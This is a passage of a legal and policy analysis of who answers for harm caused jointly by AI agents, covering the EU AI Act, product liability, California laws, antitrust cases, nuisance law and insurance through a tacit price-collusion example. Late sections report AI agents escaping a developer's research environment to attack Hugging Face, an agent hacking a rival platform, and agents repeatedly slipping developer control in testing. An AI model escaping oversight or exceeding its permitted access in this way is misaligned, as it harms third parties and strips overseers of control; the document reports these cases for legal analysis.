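If the EU added retail pricing to Annex III, each vendor would have to identify reasonably foreseeable risks under Article 9. After the experiments by Fish and colleagues, a vendor could hardly call matched prices unforeseeable. Nugteren makes a similar point about interactions in general, but adds that no provider can test its agent against every agent it might meet.

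The Act also requires providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can include misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. But misuse means use that departs from the system's intended purpose, so it doesn't cover a pricing agent that raises its owner's profit as the vendor intended.

Article 72 looks more promising because it requires providers to collect data on how their systems perform after sale, including, "where relevant", "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems" (European Commission, *Article 72*). A vendor that serves three of the ten sellers could compare those three agents and notice that each matches price cuts, but it would know the other seven only from their public prices. The Act also gives the vendor no way to combine its findings with those of other vendors, which Nugteren considers one of the main gaps.

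The monitoring is also limited by its purpose. Providers collect the data to check that their own systems still meet the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. A vendor could find that its agent met all of them while prices stayed high.

Deployers have a duty that fits compliant agents better, because following the provider's instructions isn't enough to meet it. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must follow those instructions, put competent people in charge and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use.

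But a seller would have to recognise the danger using only its own agent's behaviour and nine public prices, and then give up the extra profit. It must also keep its logs for at least six months. The European Commission took 28 months to reach a fine in the AliExpress case, so a seller could lawfully delete most of the relevant records before a case of that length ended.

### Passing duties along the supply chain

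Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns an ordinary system to a high-risk use. For example, a seller that adapts its pricing agent to rank applicants for warehouse jobs takes over the provider's duties.

In July 2026 the EU amended this article and many others through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original provider must now give the new provider technical documentation, a description of known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with the companies that supply their models and tools, though suppliers of free, open-source tools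 other than general-purpose models are exempt. Breaches of these duties can now lead to fines.

These rules address a problem that Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) identify in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*: no company in an AI supply chain has all the relevant information. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know their own plans but may never hear of the weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible but also consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

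However, the ten sellers are competitors using similar tools, not links in one supply chain. Article 25 could help a seller learn more from its own vendor, but it doesn't require vendors to share information with each other. If the sellers exchanged pricing plans to fill this gap, they could easily get into trouble with a competition authority.

### Reporting an incident that nobody caused alone

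Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident once it has established a causal link, or the reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

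An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An overcharge of a few dollars per blender hardly qualifies as serious harm to property, even if it adds up to $100,000 a month. The fundamental rights category requires that someone breached an obligation, and none of the sellers did. Collective harm to patients or a power grid could qualify, since those categories don't require a breach.

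The causal link is a further obstacle to reporting, because each of ten providers might truthfully conclude that the harm would have happened without its agent, and so report nothing. The word "indirectly" leaves room for a broader reading, in which contributing to the harm is enough. The Commission could have endorsed that reading in its 2025 draft guidance on Article 73, but it didn't, according to *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026). The paper, two of whose three authors work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the draft assumes one system and one event behind each incident. The draft's introduction also excludes incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025), so the draft gives no help with an incident that results partly from such a model's tendencies and partly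 from how a vendor set up the agent.

If reports are filed, they may go to different authorities. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office has supervised most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, along with AI systems that are part of a very large online platform. National authorities supervise most others. Suppose ten recruitment agents together cause a serious incident. Four come from the company that trained their model, and six come from vendors that rent a model. Reports on the four would go to the AI Office, and reports on the six would go to authorities in the countries where the incident occurred.

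National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident, so a Commission official could in principle compare all ten reports, which makes the split less damaging. But each report would be based on a separate set of logs, and the official would have all ten only if every provider had decided that its own agent was a likely cause.

### Acting against a system that complies

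Article 82 comes closest to a rule on harm without fault. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company to remove the risk. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU. The European Commission then reviews the national decision, according to its *Article 82* page. The AI Office has the same power over the systems it supervises.

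In a hypothetical case, ten employers use agents to screen job applications, and each agent wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants, an error rate assumed to be acceptable under the Act. If the agents make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject a given suitable applicant is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If they run on one model and make identical mistakes, all ten reject the same 5% of suitable applicants.

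An authority could order one provider to change its agent. If the new version still wrongly rejects 5% of suitable applicants, but its mistakes are now independent of the others', the share rejected by all ten falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400. That single order would make a large difference, although many of the people it helped would still be rejected by the other nine employers.

The marketplace is different because changing one pricing agent may leave the other nine free to keep prices high. The authority would then need to act against most of the sellers' agents. One order could cover them if they all came from the same vendor. Otherwise the authority would have to evaluate several systems separately, and each provider could object that its product was no riskier than its competitors'. The AI Office, rather than the national authority, might also supervise some of the agents.

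Authorities can give such orders only to the parties that the Act calls operators, so they couldn't use Article 82 to make the marketplace company limit how often all ten sellers change their prices, even if that were the simplest remedy. A recital reproduced by the Future of Life Institute also restricts the procedure for risky systems to those that are high-risk, prohibited or in breach of transparency rules, which excludes ordinary pricing agents.

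### When several agents count as one system

In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Nugteren reports that the draft treats several components as one system if together they influence a high-risk decision, and that this expressly includes agents whose linked actions serve one high-risk purpose. If a bank used one agent to read a customer's payslips, another to estimate the risk of default and a third to draft the loan decision, the provider couldn't avoid the rules by describing the first agent as a mere document reader.

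This is an improvement for agents inside one organisation. The sepsis experiment showed that a team can do much worse than one agent running on the same model. If the law treats such a team as one high-risk system, its provider has to assess the team as a whole and can't rely on tests of each member.

The draft also covers general-purpose agents, which have so many uses that none is obviously the intended one. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the draft would treat them as high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms wouldn't be enough if the other documents showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

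Neither rule applies to the ten sellers, because their agents work for separate owners and serve no common purpose. Retail pricing also isn't a high-risk purpose. The guidelines were still a draft when Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) described them in late July.

### What critics want to change

Nugteren makes nine recommendations, most of which the Commission and its AI Office could carry out through guidance and technical standards. The recommendations include verifiable identifiers for agents, joint investigations when several providers' systems are involved, and tests that put agents under competitive pressure or give them conflicting instructions. Buyers would get templates for specifying how an agent should log its actions and coordinate with others. Developers would have to describe how their models behave around other agents and state where they haven't tested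 this.

Companies could run such tests in the regulatory sandboxes provided for in the Omnibus, where they try out AI under an authority's supervision. Every EU country must have at least one sandbox in operation by August 2027, and the AI Office may set up another for the systems it supervises. Several vendors could put their pricing agents into a simulated shop in a sandbox without affecting real customers.

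Nugteren would give system providers and deployers the main responsibility for testing, because they know where an agent will work. That makes sense for a hospital or bank that controls its own systems. A seller on a marketplace can't run tests with nine competitors' agents, though the marketplace operator might be able to require copies of all ten agents for a trial. Neither Nugteren's recommendations nor the Act gives platform operators a specific role.

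The most ambitious proposal would treat sufficiently autonomous agents as high-risk in any field. Nugteren prefers to consider both how far an agent acts without being prompted and how sensitive its tools are. A pricing agent acts unprompted every few hours but can do little except post a price, so it might still not count as high-risk. The Commission can add new uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, so adding retail pricing, or autonomous agents in general, would probably take new legislation.

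The same difficulty affects the proposal by Fernández Ashman and colleagues, who want the guidance on Article 73 to cover interactions between systems, harm that builds up over many events, and harm that isn't physical. One of their examples is the German petrol market. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and software that sets petrol prices isn't high-risk, so no guidance could make those price rises reportable. Their changes could still help with recruitment, credit or electricity networks.

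They also want confidential channels through which researchers, users and whistleblowers can report incidents. The Act already lets people complain about an infringement, and the AI Office can investigate complaints about systems it supervises. This process is of little use to someone who has found a harmful pattern but no infringement.

Gardhouse and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that the Act works best for a product with clear boundaries, stable risks and a known chain of suppliers. An agent may change its behaviour as it learns, find new tools and deal with other companies' systems, so regulators would need to monitor agents in use and be able to intervene. They find these problems even where the Act is strictest, since most of their paper concerns agents that are high-risk and also run on a model with systemic risk. The ten pricing agents are much further from the Act's reach.

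### Whether other laws already do the job

Nugteren accepts that the AI Act shouldn't cover every harm agents cause together, and suggests that competition law may suit some kinds of collusion better. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that most enforcement against AI in the EU still relies on older data protection, consumer and competition laws. Competition authorities have investigated prices for decades, and they can fine companies that benefit from collusion.

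They can also cover some cases involving shared software. In 2016 the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian travel-booking system whose administrator had messaged travel agencies about a cap on discounts. The Court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they had, for example, publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it. If a vendor told the ten sellers that its agent would keep all their prices up, sellers that kept using the agent might be in a similar position.

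In the marketplace example, nobody sent such a message. EU law bans agreements and concerted practices between companies, but it lets each one adapt independently to what its competitors do. So in this case, competition law has much the same gap as the AI Act. Germany's competition authority, however, has been able since 2023 to order changes in a market where competition is seriously and persistently disrupted, even if no company has broken the law.

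Financial law leaves a smaller gap. Under MiFID II, trading firms must already prevent their algorithms from contributing to a disorderly market, whether or not those algorithms use AI. The AI Act partly defers to such rules. A bank can meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by following the governance rules in financial law, and the Omnibus generally keeps financial institutions' AI under their existing supervisors. A second set of duties for the same trading program would probably increase paperwork more than it improved safety.

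Many other shared environments have no such law. If ten companies' agents waste a shared computing budget or crowd one another out of a queue, there may be no cartel to investigate and no financial regulator responsible. Chambers calls unplanned behaviour in groups of agents a key gap in EU regulation and notes that the EU has no dedicated framework for such groups.

### What applies in December 2026

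The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products, but the Omnibus postponed both dates. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general starting date unchanged, so the remaining rules began to apply while the most important ones for agents did not.

| Date | What starts to apply |
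|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers, including Article 55 |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties of model developers |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

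Article 73, which covers incident reports, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. On a natural reading, providers therefore have nothing to report yet, and authorities have no high-risk systems to correct under Article 82.

The guidance on reporting is also late. The Commission was supposed to issue it by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft for public consultation that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Nugteren was still calling it a draft in mid-2026. Commission guidelines of this kind aren't legally binding, although Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidance to be binding from August 2026. The delay at least gives the Commission time to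 add incidents that involve several systems.

Older systems may stay outside the rules for much longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Nugteren asks when an agent that learns from experience has changed so much that it needs a new assessment. It is similarly unclear when such learning would count as a significant design change, because an agent could behave quite differently after a year of use without any engineer having redesigned it.

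Under the Act, the Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The clearest cases for using these powers involve agents that break rules. Reed and colleagues, for example, cite a July 2026 report in The Times that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. A case like that is unlikely to settle who is responsible for harm caused by agents that follow the rules.

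The Act also leaves unclear how far it covers a developer's own experiments. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's development. If the exemption overrides this duty, the Commission may have little control over experiments in which a developer lets many unreleased agents interact, even when the experiments themselves put outsiders at risk.

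## Should the model developer or the deployer pay?

The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it gives victims no right to compensation. Shoppers who overpaid for a blender and a job applicant whom ten employers' agents wrongly rejected must rely on other laws. Leaving aside the platform, they could seek compensation from the company that trained the model or the companies that deployed the agents.

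### The case for charging the developer

A developer can correct many agents at once. If six of the ten pricing agents run on one model that tends to avoid price wars, retraining that model could change all six, including those whose owners don't know what tacit collusion is. The choice of model seems to affect how agents treat each other, as it did when Paliskara and colleagues had agents share a computing budget.

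The argument is strongest when copies of one model make the same mistake. If ten employers' agents reject the same good applicant, each employer's choices may explain its own rejection, but the pattern comes from the shared model. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He sued Workday, and in 2024 a federal judge let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as the employers' agent. The trade publication PYMNTS points out that under this theory the vendor could be directly liable, as well as the employer. Workday denies discriminating. The case isn't about harm without fault, because discrimination is illegal, but the court was at least willing to consider one supplier's responsibility for many customers' decisions.

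Other kinds of herding depend less on the model. If a developer had to pay for a market-wide fall like those in Kohli's simulation, it would mostly be paying for harm caused by risk rules that the wealth-management firms had set.

Large developers can usually afford to compensate people, while a small seller may not be able to. But making developers pay wouldn't necessarily make their customers more careful. Suppose a developer has a million customers, and 1,000 of them run pricing agents that each overcharge shoppers by $10,000 a year. The developer owes $10 million a year. If it can't tell these customers from the rest, it will probably raise everyone's subscription by $10 a year, so a seller that gains $10,000 from high prices will pay only $10 towards the damage. The developer could charge more for pricing work or require sellers to reimburse it, but only if it knew which customers were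 using its model to set prices. It can't know this when customers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

It might also ban pricing work altogether, much as Craigslist closed its personals section. Small shops would lose a useful tool. Large retailers could build their own agents on an open-weight model, and shoppers might pay just as much.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) takes seriously the risk that liability will discourage useful work, but thinks it is limited. Using economic analysis, he finds that AI mostly resembles ordinary products, and that special problems arise mainly with very complex systems and with systems that largely benefit people who don't pay for them. For example, a system might earn its developer $1 per use, benefit outsiders by $10 and cause $3 of harm on average. Society is better off with the system, but a developer that must pay for the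 harm would lose $2 per use and withdraw it. If the benefits went to the developer's customers instead, it could raise its price by $3 and keep offering the system. Pricing agents are closer to the second case, because the sellers who pay for them also keep the extra profit.

### The case for charging the deployer

The seller chose to use an agent, told it to maximise profit and kept the money. In simple cases, courts already expect the deployer to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

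Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a proposal from three Harvard researchers who compare AI systems with animals in medieval English law. A low-risk system with a clear owner is like a Pomeranian, and a riskier one under human control is like a pit bull. The owner is responsible for both, but the riskier system needs closer regulation. An open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified is like a fox, which belongs to nobody but does limited harm, and a dangerous agent that nobody controls is like a wolf.

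This works well for one dog. When dogs with different owners attack a flock together, courts have disagreed about who pays. A New York court held in 1837 that each owner owed only for the damage his own dog had done. A farmer who found his sheep already dead could hardly prove which dog had done what. In *Arneil v Paterson* (1931), Britain's House of Lords held each of two owners liable for all the damage because the dogs had acted together. Courts would face the same choice with the ten sellers, and it would be harder because none of the agents did any harm on its own.

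*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a seller can be liable even if nobody could have predicted what its agent would do, because a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. That seems right for agents that exceed their instructions, since several have done so publicly. It is a little harsh on a shopkeeper who hasn't read the economics experiments on matched prices and so may not know that pricing agents carry this risk.

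The seller's other excuse is that it can't see or stop the other nine agents. A law could avoid this problem by making each seller return only what it gained. If ten sellers each collect an extra $10,000 a month, returning that money refunds the whole $100,000, and nobody has to work out how much of the harm each agent caused. A court would still have to estimate what the blenders would otherwise have cost. A seller that expected to get caught only half the time would come out $5,000 a month ahead on average, so deterrence would require penalties on top of refunds.

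This method doesn't work for harm that brings nobody a profit. Agents that waste a shared computing budget or keep an urgent patient waiting leave no gains to return. A small seller may also have spent the money or gone out of business before anyone noticed the overcharge.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. California closed one of them with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still offer evidence about causation, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

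If a shopper sues one of the ten sellers, the seller therefore can't argue that its agent decided by itself to match every price cut. But it can still argue that the other nine agents would have kept prices high anyway. AB 316 also doesn't add a duty, so the shopper would normally still have to show that the seller failed to use ordinary care, the existing test that the California Senate Judiciary Committee cites in its analysis of the bill.

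The law also doesn't divide damages among the companies involved. Anita Srinivasan objects that when agents from three companies interact, AB 316 doesn't specify which company loses the defence. On a plain reading they all do, but a court must still decide how much each owes. Under an older California rule, defendants at fault are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, while each owes only its own percentage of the damages for pain and suffering. That rule helps when all three companies were careless, but if the jury finds that none of them was, it has no percentages to assign.

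### Europe's new rules on defective products

Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product, no matter how careful the manufacturer was. Software, including an AI system, counts as a product even if customers only reach it over the internet. The rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

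Within its limits, the directive tends to make the developer pay. It treats the company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer, and a company that supplies the model can be liable as the maker of a component. A business that only uses the system isn't a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies it. A manufacturer that can still update the software remains in control of the product, so it can't always escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale.

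Free, open-source software falls outside the directive if its creators supply it outside any commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, and the creators aren't. A pricing-agent vendor that chose a free, open-source model could therefore have to pay for harm caused by defects in the model as well as in its own code.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider how people will foreseeably use the product, whether it can keep learning, and the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products connected to it.

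Suppose ten companies sell agents that run home heat pumps, and each agent waits for the cheapest electricity. When the price drops at 2 a.m., all the agents in one neighbourhood switch on in the same second, and the surge ruins people's appliances. Each agent did what its maker had promised. A victim could argue that every maker should have foreseen this and added a random delay of a few minutes. A maker could reply that "together with" doesn't cover a neighbour's heat pump, because the clause seems to have been written for devices that one household connects, such as a door lock and a phone app. No court has yet had to decide between these readings.

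*EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that several companies can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage, so the victim could choose to pursue only the richest. The original 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, left the division of compensation among the companies to national law. The final directive also lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to seek a share from a very small software company. Courts may presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

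But joint liability applies only to companies that are each already liable. If a court treats each of the ten agents as safe, the damage they did together doesn't make any of them defective.

The directive also limits claims to death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It excludes pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination, so the overcharged shoppers and the rejected job applicant couldn't claim. The urgent patient in the clinic could claim if the delay caused an injury and the scheduling agent was defective, but researchers who lost work data couldn't.

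Some EU countries have schemes that compensate people harmed by a medicine even if it had no defect. The directive mentions these schemes in a recital and leaves them unchanged. A similar fund for collective harm from AI agents would avoid the argument about defects, though someone would have to decide which companies pay into it.

### The law that Europe dropped

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, they would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI to behave as it did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October.

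The shoppers didn't lose much, because they would still have had to show that a seller was at fault, and pricing agents mostly aren't high-risk systems. The rejected applicant lost more, because recruitment software is high-risk and its records may be the only evidence of what went wrong. Anyone with a claim based on fault must now rely on the national law of one of 27 countries.

### When competitors share pricing software

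Competition law does cover overcharges, and some recent American cases involve a vendor that supplies many competitors. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private details of their leases and that its software used those details to recommend rents to the whole group. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least a year old. The company admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine.

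More than two dozen landlords, who were the deployers, agreed to settle a class action by renters for over $141 million, including $50 million from Greystar, the largest American landlord. The vendor changed its software and the landlords paid the renters, which is a sensible division of responsibility if both took part in the arrangement.

These cases depended on the private data. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because buying the same product from one vendor doesn't in itself restrain competition. The guests who sued had dropped the argument that the hotels pooled confidential information through the software. The ten sellers' agents read only public prices, so the sellers resemble the hotels more than the landlords.

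Legislators have since gone further. California's AB 325, which also took effect in January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that at least two businesses use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and pressuring another business into adopting the price it recommends. It also makes it easier to get a case past its first stage, since a plaintiff no longer has to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York has a stricter law, but only for housing. It bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords to recommend rents.

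A language model that six blender sellers use to track one another's prices might well count as a common pricing algorithm in California. That alone wouldn't make anyone liable, because the law also requires an agreement or pressure. A rule like New York's could apply to sellers who never made an agreement, but would also apply to shops that use software to match a competitor's discount.

If plaintiffs prove an agreement, each participant can owe three times the entire overcharge under American federal law, and the Supreme Court held in 1981 that a participant who pays can't make the others contribute. A single seller could owe $300,000 for each month of high prices. If the agents merely watched each other and reached the same price, the seller would probably owe nothing, although shoppers would have lost just as much.

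### Hundreds of agents and one company

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes coordinated action by hundreds of agents that got out of OpenAI's research environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

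The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's business and make the company give up profits from the risky practices. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

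As developer, deployer and platform operator, OpenAI trained the models, put the agents to work and ran the environment where they worked, so it doesn't matter much which of the hundreds of agents took the decisive step. Hacking is also illegal. The ten sellers' case involves separate companies whose agents follow the rules, so the lawsuit is a poor guide to who should pay in such cases.

In another lawsuit that month, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four campaign groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI models acted without human control. The groups want court orders rather than damages. A court can order each company to change its conduct without working out how much of the harm each one caused.

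### Whether public nuisance could reach many deployers

A public nuisance is something that interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people at once. Public officials in California can ask a court to order those responsible to end it (called abatement), without waiting for each victim to sue. The complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company's experiments are a public nuisance because they endanger anyone with a connected computer. The Florida Attorney General has also made a nuisance claim against OpenAI, over harm from ChatGPT.

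The doctrine suits independent contributors better than most doctrines do. In *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), an English case about a blocked right of way, the judge imagined a hundred people who each leave a wheelbarrow in a passage. Together the wheelbarrows make the passage useless, and no owner can defend himself by saying that his own did no harm, even though one alone would bother nobody. In 1880, California's Supreme Court similarly let a plaintiff sue several people together for an order to stop diverting water from a stream, although none of them alone had taken enough to hurt him.

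If 1,000 people each had an agent check a government website once a second for an open driving-test appointment, the agents would together send 60,000 requests a minute. The site would stop working for everyone, even though any one agent would have gone unnoticed. A court could follow the wheelbarrow case and order every owner to slow down. Obeying the site's rules wouldn't necessarily protect the owners, since in California only the express authority of a statute prevents something from being a nuisance. But officials would first have to find all 1,000 owners, while the website's operator could limit requests the same afternoon.

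A nuisance case can also produce money. In 2017 a California appeals court held three paint companies jointly liable for the cost of removing lead paint from homes built before 1951, without requiring proof of whose paint was on which wall. The companies settled for $305 million two years later. But they had promoted the paint for indoor use knowing it poisoned children, and a seller who only asked an agent to maximise profit has done nothing comparable.

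Nuisance law is a poor fit for high prices because an overcharge doesn't make shoppers ill or block their use of property. Some courts also resist using nuisance law to regulate whole industries. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law didn't extend to selling opioid painkillers. Nuisance law looks more promising for harms such as overloaded websites and damaged networks, mostly as a way to stop them.

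### Four ways to divide the bill

Srinivasan is mainly concerned with chains in which one company's agent splits up a task and passes pieces to other companies' agents. Existing law is hard to apply to these chains. The rules on defective components are based on a manufacturer selecting the parts in advance, but a coordinating agent may pick its helpers while it works. The rules on employers' liability depend on a person having authorised the act, and nobody may have chosen that combination of agents. Srinivasan suggests that legislators could adopt proportional shares, joint liability, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible.

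Suppose a chain of three agents causes a loss of $100,000, and a court finds the companies behind them 20%, 30% and 50% at fault. The third company is bankrupt. With proportional shares, the victim collects $20,000 from the first company and $30,000 from the second, and loses the other $50,000. With joint liability, the victim can collect all $100,000 from the first company. If that company can then recover 60% from the second, in line with their relative fault, it pays $40,000 in the end, although it was only 20% at fault. That seems harsh on the first company, but the victim had even less say in choosing the third.

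Presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is liable would give it a strong reason to record each hand-off, because good records might show that another company's agent was at fault. The developer is also well placed to keep these records. If they show that no agent was at fault, the presumption stands and the developer pays. The rule therefore assigns liability even when causation is diffuse, which proportional fault can't do.

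But the company that built the coordinating agent may not have trained its model, so legislators would have to specify which of the two should pay. Either company might also respond by having the coordinating agent delegate only to that company's own agents. That would make responsibility clearer, but it would shut out smaller competitors and leave more agents running on the same model.

The legal paper *Operational Agency* proposes a more detailed method. Its Operational Agency Graph maps how developers, companies that adapt models, deployers, users and AI agents affected one another. For each AI system, a court would examine how strongly the system pursued a goal, how well it could predict consequences and what safety measures it had. The court would use these in place of intent, foresight and reasonable care, which a machine can't have in the legal sense, to identify the people whose choices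 produced these characteristics.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy legally protected material from the web. The user gave a lawful instruction and didn't know about the copying. The developer can argue that its product has many legitimate uses. A court using the graph might place more of the blame on the developer if the product had no built-in check for protected material, or on the user if the user had switched the check off.

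This could help divide blame between one seller and its suppliers. For all ten sellers, though, the graph would contain ten similar paths leading to the same high price, and it would give no reason to assign more blame to one path than another.

| Method | Chain of three companies' agents | Ten independent sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional shares | Each company pays for its own fault, and the victim loses any share a bankrupt company owed | There is no fault to divide |
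| Joint liability | The victim can collect everything from any liable company | It helps only if another rule first makes the sellers liable |
| Presumption against the coordinating agent's developer | That developer pays unless it can rebut the presumption | There is no coordinating agent |
| Operational Agency Graph | A court traces each agent's conduct back to human choices | The court finds ten similar sets of choices |

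In Britain, victims of self-driving car crashes can be paid before anyone settles who is liable. The research group interface cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. Under an earlier law, the victim claims from the car's insurer, which pays and then pursues whoever was at fault. This leaves the work of understanding the software to the insurer, which can afford experts, rather than to the victim.

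### Whether anyone will insure it

That approach can work for AI agents only if insurers are willing to cover them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that Great American, AIG and W.R. Berkley have been seeking to exclude AI-related liabilities that arise from systemic risks. AIG said in 2025 that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

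Insurers have reason to be cautious if many agents can fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a $100,000 claim each year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and rarely more than 20, so $2 million is nearly always enough to cover them. If every business runs the same model and they all fail at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one. The average annual cost is $100 per business either way, but the insurer needs 500 times as much in reserve in the second case.

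This problem remains if the developer pays, because one company would owe the same $1 billion in one year. Charging 10,000 deployers spreads the bill, but many would need insurance to pay their share. An insurer could reduce its risk by covering deployers that use different models, though Kohli's results suggest that it should also check whether their agents follow the same rules about when to sell.

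Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for deployers could discourage businesses from using agents at all if they can't manage or insure the risk. That is a good reason to phase in the rule or cap what small deployers owe, but a weaker reason to have no rule, because the shoppers and patients who now bear the losses usually can't insure against them either.

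## Should the platform operator or a public regulator be in charge of the whole?

A seller that must refund its customers can't control the other nine agents, and a developer can't retrain a model that belongs to another company. The marketplace company can suspend all ten pricing agents in an afternoon. A competition authority could perhaps order it, and other marketplaces in the country, to do so. But the company and the authority each have reasons not to act, and some agents trade where there is no marketplace company.

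### What an operator can do

Before each new pricing agent posts its first price, the company can make it trade in a copy of the shop, against copies of the agents already there, and watch what happens when a test seller cuts its price. Reid and colleagues recommend joint tests because no seller can accurately simulate its competitors' agents by itself. A pass may not stay valid for long, because agents that compete today might stop if two sellers leave. In simulations by Keppo and colleagues, patient agents charged close to the competitive price when there were five of them and far more when there were three.

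The company can also tie every agent to a verified owner. If four of the ten shops turn out to belong to one person, their identical prices are one firm's decision, and shoppers have fewer than ten independent sellers to choose from.

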